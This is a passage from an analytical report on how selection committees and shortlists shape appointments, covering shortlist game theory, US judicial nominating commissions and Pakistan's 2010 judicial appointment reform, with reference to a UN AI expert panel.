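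The size of the pool matters as much as the length of the list. If the candidates at 0 and 1 withdraw, a list of five has to run from 2 to 6, and the appointee moves from 4 to 6 even though neither side's preferences have changed. Barberà and Coelho prove a related result: if a candidate whom everyone likes least withdraws, this can help the government and never hurts it, even though that candidate had no chance of the job. They also point out that someone could manipulate the procedure by bringing in near-copies of a candidate. For example, a list of three applicants who all stood at 4 would give the government no real choice.

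When a law requires the government to appoint from a shortlist, the government's power over the choice depends largely on how many suitable people applied. A shortlist of three from four candidates guarantees the government its first or second choice. With 2,600 candidates, the number who applied to the UN Panel, a shortlist of three would guarantee only that the government could avoid the two it liked least.

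At a certain list length, it makes no difference who writes the list. With seven names, the result is 6 whether the committee writes the list and the government picks from it, or the government writes it and the committee picks. *Mechanisms to Appoint Arbitrator Panels or Sets of Judges by Compromise* (Barberà and Coelho, 2024) describes a method for finding this length and credits it to the economist Hervé Moulin. One side sets the number of names and the other then decides who will write the list, much as one child cuts a cake and the other chooses the first slice. The method is attractive for two sides of equal standing, but a government that can write the appointment rules alone has little reason to agree to it.

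### Divided committees

When committee members disagree, the majority may lose control of the shortlist, depending on the voting rule. Suppose a committee of three must list three names, and two members prefer candidate 4 while the third, a government ally, prefers candidate 9. If each member votes for three names, the two can outvote the ally and submit 2, 3 and 4. If each votes for only one name and the three most popular go forward, the ally can always get 9 onto the list, and the government will appoint 9. Barberà and Coelho give a similar example, in which one member out of three secures the government's first choice.

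Committees commonly give each member fewer votes than there are places on the list, which stops a bare majority from choosing every name. Chile's supreme court judges, for example, each voted for three names for their list of five. But when the minority is close to the government, this rule also weakens the committee, because the government can get a name onto the list with only a seat or two.

For the same reason, a fair list should be shorter when the committee is split. Barberà and Coelho consider a committee of seven choosing among ten candidates, where any minority ranks the candidates in exactly the reverse order of the majority. To give the committee and the government equal power, the list needs seven names if all seven members agree, six if they split six to one, and only two if they split five to two.

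### When the government can refuse

In the example so far, the government has had to appoint someone from the list. If the list is only advisory, the government will appoint candidate 9. A weaker right to refuse the list has a smaller effect. Suppose the government can reject one list of three, and the committee can't use those names again. If the government rejected 2, 3 and 4, the committee would then offer 0, 1 and 5, and the government would appoint 5. The committee may as well put 5 on the first list.

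If a refusal leaves the seat empty, the outcome depends on how much the government minds a vacancy. A government that would rather have nobody than anyone below 6 can hold out for 6, however short the list. Rules on refusals vary a good deal. Under Catholic canon law, the Pope may accept a name from the list of proposed bishops or consult further. In Chile, the president's choice also needed the approval of two thirds of the senate, but if the senate refused, the court replaced the rejected name and so kept control of the list.

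A government can also threaten to appoint the listed person the committee likes least if a list of three leaves out 5. If the committee still submitted 2, 3 and 4, carrying out the threat would mean appointing 2, who is worse for the government than 4, so the threat is not credible if the two sides deal with each other only once. Barberà and Coelho take threats seriously because governments and committees usually have a lasting relationship, in which a government might accept a bad appointment now to get better lists later. By their results, threats in this example can win the government at most 5 with a list of three and 6 with a list of five. An honest committee would produce the same outcomes, so threats can at best cancel out the effect of the padding.

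Some people punish padded shortlists, even at a cost to themselves. *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2014) tested shortlists on 88 students at New York University. One player listed three of five options, and the other chose one of those three. Each option was worth between nothing and a dollar to each player. When the players' preferences were exactly opposed, theory predicted that the middle option would be chosen, and it was in 82 per cent of rounds.

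The students behaved differently when a compromise was available. In one version, both players ranked the same option second and disliked the same two options. A selfish player would list their own favourite with the two bad options, but 42 per cent of those writing lists included the compromise. Some players who received a selfish list deliberately picked an option that was bad for both, and 11 per cent of rounds ended that way. In a similar version with no compromise available, only 3 per cent did. The students seem to have resented a selfish list mainly when the other player could have written a fairer one. The stakes were tiny and the players changed partners every round, so a minister with years of appointments ahead has more to gain from punishing a committee than the students had from punishing each other.

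### Quality and slates

Committees may also care about competence. Barberà and Coelho mention this as a second reason to split an appointment between two sides, since each can then judge what it knows best. American federal managers long had to choose from the three highest-scoring applicants, a rule meant to keep the list neutral.

High standards can reduce a committee's power. If the candidates at 0, 1 and 2 are poor scientists and the committee refuses to list them, it loses most of its padding. A list of three must now include someone at 5 or higher, and a list of five runs from 3 to 7, so the government can appoint the candidate at 7 instead of the one at 4. The committee may also choose to concede this. If the candidate at 7 is outstanding, it might prefer that person to the one at 4 and pad the list to make sure the government appoints them. Neither result is a failure if the aim was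 to get a good panel, but someone who counted only the appointees' politics would conclude that the committee had done very little.

Most assessment bodies have many seats to fill at once. Barberà and Coelho extend the rule to this case and find that the government's power comes only from the names beyond the number of seats. If there are three seats for the original eleven candidates, a committee that must list five people can submit 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5, and the government will appoint 3, 4 and 5, the panel the committee wanted. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice submits two more names than it has vacancies. The president can therefore turn away two people whether there is one seat or ten, and that power matters far less when there are ten.

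A slate, such as the one for the UN Panel, has only as many names as there are seats, so a government's only leverage is the threat to refuse it. The strength of that threat depends on how much the government minds having no panel. Suppose a government judged a three-person slate by its average position and would reject an average below 6. The committee could offer 4, 5 and 9, which would give the government its favourite expert and still leave the committee with a majority on the panel.

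### If the government picks the committee

All of this assumed that the committee's preferred point was 4. If the government appoints the committee, it can choose people who prefer 9. They will put 9 on a list of any length, and the government will appoint 9, as it would have done without a committee. The committee may even make matters worse if the public thinks the appointment was independent. A loyal committee would help only if it also insisted on competence. It might then reject an unqualified friend of the government at 9 and list a better scientist at 8.

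A government also benefits from partial control of the committee. With a list of three, a government that moves the committee from 4 to 7 also moves the appointee from 4 to 7. Lengthening the list from three names to five would not help the government if the committee acts strategically. Elkind, Pasechnik and Wooldridge, in *Strategic Considerations in the Design of Committees*, study a general form of this problem, in which a central authority tries to assign people to committees so that their votes produce the decisions it wants.

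Political scientists use the term "ally principle" for the idea that people who appoint others to act for them prefer those who share their views. *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* describes the standard model, in which a politician hands authority to one official and picks whoever is closest ideologically. A government that uses a selection committee still has this motive, which gives it a reason to choose committee members who share its views.

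The principle has exceptions. *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* finds that replacing the single official with a hierarchy is enough to undermine it, and *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) finds that it can also fail when the official's bias is moderate. Bargaining can create another exception. Suppose a committee has two members who split the difference between their positions, and the opposition has already appointed one at 4. If the government appoints an ally at 9, the committee settles on 6.5. If it appoints someone at 10 instead, the committee settles on 7, which is closer to what the government wants. Parties that share the seats on a committee may therefore appoint people more extreme than themselves.

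Governments are likely to focus on whichever step decides the appointment, so control tends to shift to earlier steps in the process. If a minister appoints freely, the deciding step is the minister's own choice. If a committee writes a short, binding list, the contest shifts to seats on the committee. If judges or scientific academies fill those seats, a government might try to change the eligibility rules, the length of the list or the way candidates are nominated. The UN negotiations fit this pattern loosely, since governments argued more about who could nominate and select the experts than about any particular expert. But this is weak evidence, because they had to settle the rules before there were any candidates.

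Influencing appointments through the selection committee also has drawbacks for a government. It has to choose the selectors before it knows who will apply, and they may change their minds once in office. If their terms are long and staggered, a new government inherits its predecessor's committee and may wait years before it has appointed a majority. A committee could therefore make political control slower and less certain even if every government tried to capture it.

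### Reputation, publicity and people who never apply

The model treats each appointment as a one-off game between two sides who know everything about each other and care only about the result. Real committees also have reputations. If a committee is known for padding its lists, the government may ignore them or abolish the committee, so the committee might list 5 even when it could get away with 4. Its members may also want to work with the government again, or have colleagues who would think less of them for proposing weak candidates.

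Publishing the shortlist can embarrass the committee as well as the government, because outsiders can see that candidates 2, 3 and 4 all lean the same way. Whether the committee or the government suffers more probably depends on which one the public trusts.

The model's most serious omission may be the people who never apply. It takes the eleven candidates as given, but a scientist at 1 who expects the government to choose someone else may see no point in applying. If everyone from 0 to 3 reasons this way, the committee has no one below 4 to fill out its list. It must list 4, 5 and 6, and the government appoints 6 without rejecting a list or pressuring the committee.

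## Who sits on the committee: evidence from American judicial nominating commissions

In the shortlist model, a committee has preferences of its own and acts on them. American judicial nominating commissions are a good test of this assumption, because some have existed for decades and researchers can often find out which party a judge supports.

### The Missouri Plan

Missouri set up the first system of judicial nominating commissions in 1940, and Americans call the method the Missouri Plan or, more favorably, merit selection. A commission of lawyers and lay members interviews applicants and sends the governor a short list, which in Missouri has three names. In nearly all states that use the method, the list is binding. The new judge later faces a yes-or-no retention vote.

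*Picking Judges* counts 11 states that choose their appellate judges in this classic way. *The Politics of Merit Selection* (Fitzpatrick 2009) uses a looser definition and counts 24 states and the District of Columbia. Its count includes Massachusetts, where the commission existed only by the governor's executive order, and Hawaii, where the commission itself decides whether a judge stays in office.

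Retention votes seldom remove a judge. Fitzpatrick cites a tally in which judges lost 52 of 4,588 retention votes in ten states over 34 years. Between 1980 and 2000, voters defeated about 23 per cent of the state supreme court justices who ran again in partisan elections, but fewer than 2 per cent of those who faced a retention vote. A commission's choices therefore tend to last, which gives politicians more reason to care who sits on it.

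States fill the commission's seats in very different ways. Reger, in *Gubernatorial Influence in Merit-Based Judicial Selection*, treats Kansas, Missouri and Colorado as three separate designs. In Kansas, the bar (the organised legal profession) chooses a majority of the commissioners, five of nine. In Missouri, the bar elects three of seven, the governor appoints three lay members, and a judge has the remaining seat. In Colorado, the bar chooses no commissioners, and the governor, the chief justice and the attorney general decide by majority vote who the seven lawyers on the fifteen-member commission will be.

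Sixteen of the 25 state systems Fitzpatrick compared reserved at least half their seats for lawyers or judges, and ten of the 25 gave the bar control of every seat reserved for a lawyer. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Judicial Nominating Commissions* reports that nearly two-thirds of lay members came from private industry or from the legislative or executive branch, so lay members are not necessarily ordinary citizens. Lobbyists sat on nine commissions, public defenders on five and civil legal aid providers on two.

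### Tennessee and Missouri

Fitzpatrick suspected that commissions full of lawyers would choose judges who shared lawyers' politics, and examined the commissions' appellate court nominees in Tennessee and Missouri since 1995. The bar controlled twelve of the seventeen seats in Tennessee and three of the seven in Missouri.

Tennessee records which party's primaries a person votes in. Of 87 judicial nominations, 67 per cent went to people who had voted more often in Democratic primaries than in Republican ones. Over the same years, Democrats won 51 per cent of the state House vote and 49 per cent of Tennessee's US House vote.

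Missouri keeps no such records, so Fitzpatrick used political donations instead. Among nominees who gave to either party, 87 per cent gave more to Democrats, in a state that also split about evenly between the parties. But this figure covers only 54 of 108 nominations, because the other nominees had no recorded donations. If those nominees were all Republicans, the Democratic share would fall to 44 per cent, though that is unlikely. Donations are also a weaker guide than primary voting because lawyers may donate for professional reasons. Both studies count nominations rather than people, so a lawyer whom the Tennessee commission nominated five times counts five times.

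The commissions' lists of nominees changed with the governor's party. In Tennessee, 82 per cent of nominees were Democrats under a Democratic governor and 54 per cent under a Republican. In Missouri, the figures were 94 and 72 per cent. Commissioners may have adjusted their lists to suit the governor, or different lawyers may have applied.

It is also unclear whether the bar caused the lean. In Tennessee, the speakers of the two legislative chambers appointed the commissioners, mostly from lists supplied by lawyers' associations, and both speakers were Democrats for almost the whole period. A lean among nominees also need not carry over to the judges appointed, because a Republican governor needed only one acceptable Republican on each list of three nominees.

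### All fifty states

Data from two states could not show whether commissions differ from other selection methods. In 2017, Fitzpatrick's *The Ideological Consequences of Selection* extended the comparison to 3,386 appellate judges who served in the fifty states between 1990 and 2010. Fitzpatrick classed judges as Republican or Democratic by their donations and, where the data existed, by their party registration or primary voting. He then subtracted the Republican share of each state's vote from the Republican share of its judges. The table gives the averages from donations alone.

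| How the state chooses judges | Judges compared with voters in US House elections | Judges compared with voters in state house elections |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | 16.0 points more Democratic | 14.6 points more Democratic |
| Nonpartisan election | 15.4 points more Democratic | 15.2 points more Democratic |
| Partisan election | 10.8 points more Democratic | 6.6 points more Democratic |
| Direct appointment by governor or legislature | 4.2 points more Republican | 3.4 points more Republican |

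Commissions and nonpartisan elections gave almost the same result, although no commission screens candidates in an ordinary nonpartisan election. Fitzpatrick had also expected a commission to matter less in states where the governor could abolish it at will. But judges in those states leaned at least as far left as judges in other commission states, perhaps because abolishing a commission would hurt a governor politically even where the law makes it easy.

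These averages count every state equally, and the states vary very widely. Among commission states, judges in New Hampshire were 54 points more Democratic than voters in US House elections, while judges in South Dakota were 15 points more Republican. Only four states used direct appointment, and judges in one of them, Virginia, were 33 points more Republican than its voters. The other three average about 5 points more Democratic than their voters, so excluding Virginia shrinks the difference between commissions and direct appointment from about 20 points to about 10.

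Fitzpatrick ran no tests of statistical significance and warns that all the differences might fail one. Donation records showed no party affiliation for about 60 per cent of judges in commission and appointment states, and for 85 per cent in Nebraska. Party ties are also an imperfect guide to a judge's views. The Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' organisation, supported the 2009 research, and the Searle Freedom Trust, a conservative foundation, paid for the 2017 study. This funding is a reason to seek independent confirmation, which a larger study with a different measure partly provides.

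### Do commissioners favour their own side?

Fitzpatrick offers two explanations for selector skew. One is favouritism, meaning that commissioners prefer candidates who share their politics. Many commissioners have a motive because they practise before the judges they select. For example, a lawyer who is paid a share of clients' damages benefits from judges who award damages readily.

The other explanation is mirroring. If lawyers lean left and commissioners ignore politics, the judges they choose will also lean left, whereas governors and voters would have looked for candidates closer to their own views. The selectors' own opinions cause the lean only under favouritism. Replacing the commissioners could therefore end favouritism, but mirroring would continue until different people applied or the commissioners began to consider politics.

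Fitzpatrick found that judges were about 8 points more Democratic than voters where the bar chose no commissioners, and 17 to 19 points more Democratic where it chose at least one. This difference seems at first to suggest favouritism. But the gap was no larger in the two states where the bar had a majority, perhaps because one persuasive representative is enough.

The contrast is sharper without New Hampshire, which accounts for the entire 8 points. The other six states without bar seats average almost exactly zero. But five of those six are in the north-east, where voters are fairly Democratic. A left-leaning lawyer differs less from the average voter in Massachusetts than in Oklahoma, where the bar does choose commissioners. Commissioners who ignored politics could therefore produce no gap in Massachusetts and a wide one in Oklahoma.

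To avoid this problem, researchers need to compare judges with lawyers as well as with voters. In *The Politics of Selecting the Bench from the Bar* (2017), the political scientists Bonica and Sen matched a directory of almost a million American lawyers and judges to records of political donations. They could then score 43 per cent of these people from −2 (most liberal) to +2 (most conservative). The typical lawyer scored close to Bill Clinton. Judges were generally more conservative than the lawyers in their state but more liberal than its politicians.

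They then used data on 9,768 state judges to estimate how a judge's score changes when the average lawyer or politician in the state is one point more conservative.

| How judges are chosen | Change in judge's score if lawyers are one point more conservative | Change in judge's score if politicians are one point more conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | +1.25 | −0.24 |
| Nonpartisan election | +1.10 | −0.25 |
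| Direct appointment | +0.34 (may be zero) | +0.55 |
| Partisan election | +0.05 (may be zero) | +0.59 |

Judges are ideologically closer to the state's lawyers under commissions and to its politicians under direct appointment. The small negative figures are harder to explain, but they may arise because states with conservative lawyers also tend to have conservative politicians, which makes the two influences hard to separate.

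Bonica and Sen interpret the pattern as a sign that ideology matters less in selection under commissions, which is the mirroring explanation. Under strong favouritism, a liberal majority would consistently choose its own side and produce judges more liberal than the average lawyer, but in most states judges are not. In 26 states, judges and lawyers were statistically indistinguishable in ideology, although some of those states had few judges to compare.

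Mild favouritism is harder to rule out. If a commission favoured liberals and a conservative governor then appointed the most conservative person on each list, the two biases could cancel out and leave judges who look like average lawyers. Bonica and Sen have data on judges but not on the applicants the commissions rejected. They also compare different states, and a state's politics may have influenced whether it adopted a commission. Their use of donation data seems less of a problem, since correcting for differences between donors and other lawyers barely changed the results.

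### What applicant records add

In *Does Merit Selection Work?*, Goelzhauser (2018) used public records requests to identify applicants for judgeships, and analysed the choices of commissions and governors separately. Both seemed to reward certain qualifications. Party mattered at both stages, and women were at a disadvantage at the commission stage.

A book that followed in 2019 covers 980 applicants for 112 judgeships in Nebraska between 2000 and 2016. Governors were less likely to appoint Democrats. The commissions were less likely to shortlist women and, in some versions of the analysis, Democrats. This bias against Democrats is the opposite of the favouritism that critics of the bar would expect. Nebraska had Republican governors throughout, and commissioners may have avoided applicants the governor would not want.

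Yet by Fitzpatrick's measure, Nebraska's appellate judges were 18 points more Democratic than its voters. If both findings are right, the judges leaned left because the legal profession did, despite the commissioners' preferences. But the findings are hard to combine with confidence because the 980 applicants include candidates for trial courts, the years only partly overlap, and the 18-point figure is based on the few Nebraska judges who made donations.

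Researchers could get better evidence by tracking applicants in many states before and after a commission's membership changes. If equally qualified people kept applying and the lists moved towards the new commissioners' party, that would be favouritism. If the lists still resembled the applicants, mirroring would be more likely. Researchers would need records that commissions rarely release and a good measure of ability, since one party's applicants might be stronger. Nebraska was the only state with enough data for Goelzhauser to model the choices rigorously.

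Even complete records of applicants would leave out lawyers who decided not to apply. Goelzhauser found that Alaska lawyers' decisions to apply depended partly on whether they shared the governor's party. This could explain why the lists in Tennessee and Missouri changed with the governor, even if the commissioners there ignored politics. A governor can therefore influence a commission's list without communicating with its members.

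Whether this is a fault depends on whose views judges should reflect. Fitzpatrick accepts that many people want courts to resist majorities, but sees no reason for them to do so from the left in particular. A scientific panel has less need to match the public, because its selectors may reasonably want it to reflect the balance of opinion among scientists. Favouritism would still be a problem because it would distort that balance.

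### Kansas, 2026

Mirroring gives politicians a reason to fight over the selection method even if every commissioner is fair. Bonica and Sen point out that when lawyers lean left, Democrats benefit from keeping ideology out of judicial selection and Republicans benefit from bringing it in. The parties might well swap positions if lawyers leaned right. Bonica and Sen calculate that Kansas Republicans had more to gain from ideological selection than Republicans in all but one other state.

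On 4 August 2026, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment to abolish the supreme court's nominating commission and elect the justices. The count was 378,629 to 239,017, with about 61 per cent voting to keep the commission (Fierro 2026, *Kansas votes "NO" keeping current selection process of Supreme Court Justices*). The commission will continue to send the governor three names for each vacancy. If the governor does not choose within 60 days, the chief justice makes the appointment, so a governor cannot reject all three nominees by leaving the seat empty.

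Supporters presented the amendment as more democratic. *Kansas voters reject a proposal seeking to remake the state's top court* (AP, 2026) reports that they aimed to move the court to the right so that it would overturn a 2019 ruling that the state constitution protects abortion rights. Conservatives had also objected for at least twenty years to rulings that forced the legislature to spend more on schools. *Kansas voters reject electing state Supreme Court justices as constitutional amendment fails* (Koranda, 2026) describes the amendment's defeat as a win for groups worried about abortion rights and school funding.

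The campaign fits the prediction about which party would attack a commission, but the result is weak evidence that the public trusts commissions. Many voters were probably thinking about abortion, and the ballot offered elections as the only alternative. In Tennessee, by contrast, legislators of both parties strongly supported a measure to dismantle the state's commission, and voters approved it in 2014.

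### Do commissions choose better judges?

Some political lean might be acceptable if it came with better judges. Ash and MacLeod (2016), in *Reducing Partisanship in Judicial Elections Can Improve Judge Quality*, tested whether the selection method affects judges' quality, using state supreme court opinions from 1947 to 1994. They counted how often later courts cited each judge's opinions favourably, and ranked the judges on each court from 0 to 1 every year. When a state changed its selection method, judges chosen under the old and new systems served together for a while, so they could compare colleagues on the same court in the same year. This avoids many of the problems of comparing one state with another.

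Seven states replaced partisan elections with commissions. Judges who joined under the commissions ranked 0.08 to 0.10 higher than their elected colleagues, or about one place higher on a court of nine. Their opinions received roughly 7 per cent more favourable citations. The improvement appeared even in states that assign cases at random or in rotation, so it is unlikely to be the result of these judges getting more important cases. It also held for citations by courts in other states, which do not have to follow the opinions.

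It is less clear that the commissioners' expertise made the difference. Ash and MacLeod found no improvement in the five states that moved from nonpartisan elections to commissions, although the estimate is very imprecise. In three states that only removed party labels from the ballot, quality seemed to rise by about as much as it did under commissions. That result is less certain because the new judges also received more cases, and more important ones. Still, voters may choose about as well as a commission when the ballot has no party labels, in which case much of the benefit comes from weakening party loyalty.

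Who sits on the commission may also matter less for the quality of appointees than people assume. In a book, Goelzhauser examined 447 commission-based appointments to state supreme courts between 1942 and 2016 and found that neither the governor's control over commissioners nor the balance between lawyers and lay members consistently affected how qualified or diverse the appointees were.

The findings on women can be reconciled. Ash and MacLeod found that judges who joined after states adopted commissions were more likely to be women than those who joined before, perhaps partly because more women were becoming lawyers. Goelzhauser's results suggest that commissions passed over qualified women who applied, but commissions could still have put more women on the bench than elections did.

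For an expert panel, the most useful comparison would be between a commission and direct appointment by a politician, since nobody proposes electing scientists. Too few American states switched to or from direct appointment for Ash and MacLeod to make that comparison. A reform in Pakistan that took the appointment of judges away from the president is closer to it.

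## Replacing presidential appointment of judges in Pakistan

In April 2010, Pakistan's parliament transferred the power to appoint senior judges from the president to a commission made up mostly of judges. *The Impact of Presidential Appointment of Judges* (Mehmood, 2022) found that the government then began to lose more of its court cases. The study is probably the nearest thing to an experiment on selection committees, because judges' birthdays largely decided which courts got the new appointees first.

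The new Judicial Commission nominated one person for each vacancy. By the end of 2010, serving and retired judges held eight of its eleven seats, and government law officers and members of the bar held the rest. A parliamentary committee, split equally between government and opposition, could object to a nominee, but the commission could overrule it. In the shortlist model, this is equivalent to a list of one name that the government cannot refuse.

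Politicians rarely give up control over judicial appointments. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Mehmood (2021) explains that Pakistan's politicians did so because they feared the army, whose leaders had ruled as presidents and relied on the courts to legalise their coups. Mehmood's data end in 2019, so they do not cover the period after parliament restructured the senior courts again in 2024 (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

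### How retirement dates made a comparison possible

The state won about 50 per cent of its cases before the reform and 40 per cent afterwards, but this is weak evidence that the reform caused the drop. A lawyers' movement had challenged the government in 2007, civilian rule had returned in 2008, and the 2010 amendment also ended the president's power to dismiss parliament. Any of these could have made judges more willing to rule against the state. Comparing the president's appointees with the commission's is not much better, since the two groups mostly joined at different times and may have sat on different courts.

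Mehmood needed some courts to get commission appointees sooner than others for reasons unconnected with politics. High-court judges must retire at 62. The courts sit in 16 districts, each with four benches of about seven judges, specialising in property, tax, human rights and crime. A replacement must have the same specialism as the judge who left. A bench where someone turned 62 in 2010 therefore usually got a commission appointee sooner than a bench where nobody did. For example, the property bench in Peshawar had such a vacancy in 2010, and the one in Rawalpindi did not.

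On the average bench, 11.5 per cent of judges reached retirement age that year. Mehmood used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing how the state's success rate changed on benches with many retirements and on benches with few. Suppose the rate fell by five percentage points on one bench and by two on another with fewer retirements. The method would attribute the three-point difference to the extra retirements. Comparing benches in the same district and year removes the effect of anything that changed a whole district at once.

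The timing of retirements is plausibly unrelated to politics because nobody could change the judges' ages to suit the reform. A small parliamentary committee also drafted the amendment in secret, which gave the courts little chance to prepare. Courts assign cases at random, subject to workload and specialism, and people cannot choose which district to sue in. Before 2010, the state's success rate had not clearly diverged between benches that would have many retirements that year and those that would have few.

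### How often the state won

Mehmood used a random sample of 8,446 cases from 1986 to 2019 in which the state was a party. Two teams of lawyers, who did not know the research question, read the judgments and recorded whether the state had won. The table gives estimates from the published article's online appendix, with ranges calculated from the standard errors reported there.

| Share of a bench's judges | Change in the state's success rate (percentage points) | 95% range |
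|---|---|---|
| 10% reached retirement age in 2010 | −2.0 | −2.8 to −1.2 |
| The same, using the second team's coding | −1.5 | −2.4 to −0.7 |
| 10% appointed by the commission in 2010 | −3.1 | −4.7 to −1.5 |
| 10% reached retirement age in 2009 | +0.2 | −1.0 to +1.4 |
| 10% reached retirement age in 2008 | −0.1 | −1.9 to +1.7 |
| 10% reached retirement age in 2007 | +1.2 | −0.5 to +2.8 |

The third estimate is larger than the first because some vacancies stayed empty that year. The last three rows test whether new judges simply behave differently from old ones. Newcomers also replaced the judges who retired before 2010, but under the old system, and the state did not clearly lose more often on those benches. The range for 2008 is too wide to show much on its own.

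The main estimate may be less precise than the table suggests. Rulings from the same court tend to be similar, so the margin of error depends on which rulings a researcher treats as related. The most cautious version in the appendix puts the effect between 0.1 and 3.9 points. The table's first row groups cases by district. The 2021 working paper reported a standard error three times as large for that grouping, which would make the estimate consistent with no effect, and the appendix doesn't explain the change.

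The two teams of lawyers also disagreed more than one might expect about who had won. One team recorded a state victory in 48 per cent of cases and the other in 56 per cent, perhaps because some rulings gave each side part of what it wanted. Using the second team's coding reduces the effect by about a quarter but does not eliminate it.

Mehmood also measured the quality of rulings, because judges who rule against the government more often are not necessarily better judges. By the second team's coding, where 10 per cent of a bench reached retirement age in 2010, cases finished about a month sooner and the share of rulings that the lawyers considered correct rose by 1.8 percentage points. The finding on delay is more convincing because it relies on dates recorded in the judgments. The lawyers' profession had recently campaigned against a military president, so they may have been inclined to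 consider rulings against the state correct, which would bias their ratings.

The effect came from constitutional cases, in which people challenge the government over land it has taken or rights it has denied them. In one case Mehmood describes, a judge chosen by the commission ordered the authorities to return a house they had seized and pay the owner damages. Presidential appointees had dismissed a similar petition on a technicality in 2005. Mehmood found no clear effect in ordinary criminal cases and takes this as a sign that political influence explains the result. But the estimate for criminal cases is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction, probably because each district has only one criminal bench.

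The commission's appointees did not seem to favour big business. In 435 cases against companies linked to Pakistan's twelve largest business groups, the state did somewhat better on benches with more retirements in 2010. This result is only marginally significant, so the evidence is weak.

### Different judges or bolder ones

The reform might have worked by bringing in different people or by making existing judges bolder. Mehmood favours the first explanation. The commission's appointees were 36 percentage points less likely to have held office in a bar association, where candidates run on party tickets, and 14 points less likely to have stood for a provincial or national assembly. These figures compare judges appointed before and after the reform and don't use the retirement design, so they could partly reflect a change in who wanted to be a judge.

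In the working paper, the state's success rate was 22 points lower with judges appointed by the commission than with those appointed by the president. The gap shrank to 13 points after Mehmood allowed for the judges' backgrounds. Their political activity accounted for most of that reduction, but more than half the original gap remains unexplained.

Mehmood also checked whether outcomes changed in cases decided only by presidential appointees when the new judges arrived. If 10 per cent of a bench had reached retirement age in 2010, the state's success rate in these cases fell by an estimated 0.9 percentage points, with a range from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7. This range is consistent with both no change and a change as large as the main effect. It is plausible that only the new judges ruled differently, but these data cannot establish it.

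### The estimate for expropriated land

The working paper estimates that presidential appointment led to extra land expropriations worth 0.14 per cent of GDP a year, or about $390 million. The government had succeeded in taking land in 20 per cent of the sampled cases. Because the sample covered 0.2 per cent of all cases, Mehmood inferred that the government had won about 850,000 such cases. The judgments gave market values for 57 properties, which averaged $51,280. Mehmood then calculated how much less land the government would have taken if the commission had appointed every judge, which by the main estimate would lower the state's success rate by about 20 percentage points. The reduction ranged from 0.07 per cent of GDP in 2015 to almost 0.3 per cent in 2010.

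This figure is very rough. Fifty-seven properties may not be typical of 850,000, and some of the government's victories were presumably lawful. The largest supposed saving also falls in 2010, when newly appointed judges made up only about 8 per cent of the average bench. The calculation is more a guess at what replacing every judge might achieve than a measure of what the reform saved.

The published article's abstract omits the estimate, but the appendix keeps the calculation. The appendix also gives a lower average of 0.10 per cent, apparently because it counts three years before the reform as zeros.

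### Checking the calculations

Other researchers have reproduced the main results. Hashimoto, Park and Wu (2024), in *Computational Reproducibility of "The Impact of Presidential Appointment of Judges"*, ran Mehmood's code, rewrote it in another programming language and rebuilt the main variables after asking Mehmood how. They found several minor errors, none of which changed the findings.

This makes a calculation mistake unlikely, but it does not show that the lawyers coded the judgments well or that the retirement design is sound. Most economics papers pass this kind of test. In *Computational Reproducibility and Robustness of Empirical Economics and Political Science Research*, Brodeur, Ankel-Peters and colleagues (2026) reproduced over 85 per cent of the claims in 110 recent articles. When they varied the analysis, 72 per cent of the statistically significant estimates remained significant.

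### Did the president really choose judges before 2010?

Pakistani lawyers stress how much power judges had under the old system. Chief justices recommended candidates, and in 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that the president ordinarily had to accept their recommendations and could reject them only for reasons that judges could review. Ijaz (2014), in *Judicial Appointments in Pakistan*, argues that judges therefore already dominated appointments, and that parliament meant the 2010 amendment to weaken them. Khan (2018), in *Appointing judges*, likewise says that the amendment was supposed to spread the chief justice's power. The Supreme Court then pressed parliament into a second amendment that restored judges' control.

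If so, the reform did not replace a president's free choice with a commission's. But Ijaz accepts that, because of politics, chief justices could rarely use their power freely, and a military president could presumably still get many of the judges he wanted. *Politics at the Bench* (Kureshi 2022) describes the executive's formal role as shrinking in the 1990s and again in 2010. On that account, the study measures the effect of removing the president's remaining influence, which may have been considerable but is hard to quantify.

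The commission may also have mattered less than the chief justice who led it. Under its rules, only the chief justice could propose names. Iftikhar Chaudhry, whom the military government had tried to remove in 2007, held that post throughout 2010, so the main comparison cannot separate his effect from the commission's. Counting retirements up to 2019, which adds judges chosen under later chief justices, gives a similar fall of 2.2 points for every 10 per cent of judges reaching retirement age, so it is less likely that Chaudhry alone explains the result.

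A more serious concern is that, according to Ijaz, the Supreme Court removed more than a hundred senior judges in 2009 in a single judgment about appointments and oaths during the lawyers' movement. The working paper does not mention this. It reports that 91 per cent of judges retire at 62, 3 per cent are promoted and 6 per cent die in office, which adds up to 100 per cent without any dismissals. If the court removed more judges from some benches than from others, the share due to retire in 2010 may have depended partly on politics after all. It is unclear whether this would make the estimated effect too large or too small.

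### From a high court to a scientific panel

Only fellow judges could dismiss a judge through the constitutional procedure, both before and after 2010. The study is more convincing because the reform changed how judges were appointed without changing their formal job security. But the effect appeared among people who could expect to stay until 62, whereas the UN Panel's experts serve three-year terms.

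Even secure judges were vulnerable to pressure from the executive. Kureshi reports that after 2017 the executive used information that could damage judges' reputations, and that a sizeable group became unwilling to confront the military. This happened while the commission was still choosing judges. A selection committee can keep a government's friends off a body without protecting the people it appoints from threats.

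Courts also give each appointee more influence. An average of 1.8 judges decided each case in the sample, so one new judge could easily change the result, whereas one of the UN Panel's forty members would have to persuade many others. A government that is sued also clearly wants to win. Governments may disagree about what they want from a report on AI, so a finding that displeases one of them is not necessarily a sign of independence.

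The finding that holds up best against these objections is that the state began to lose more often on the benches where more judges reached retirement age in 2010. The most likely explanation is a change in the kind of people appointed. This could plausibly apply to scientists too, since governments can favour political allies on a panel as well as on a court. But we can infer very little about an AI panel from the size of the effect. Judges dominated Pakistan's commission, so the study is evidence about letting a profession choose its own members, not about a committee whose seats governments share.

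## When insiders or industry control the selection committee

Keeping politicians out of appointments often leaves the decision to the profession that supplies the candidates or the industry the appointees will assess. When Pakistan's judges took over appointments to the bench, the state began to lose more of its cases. Slovakia gave its judges similar powers in 2002, but within a decade the most senior judge was using those powers to reward allies and punish critics.

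### Why small groups get their way

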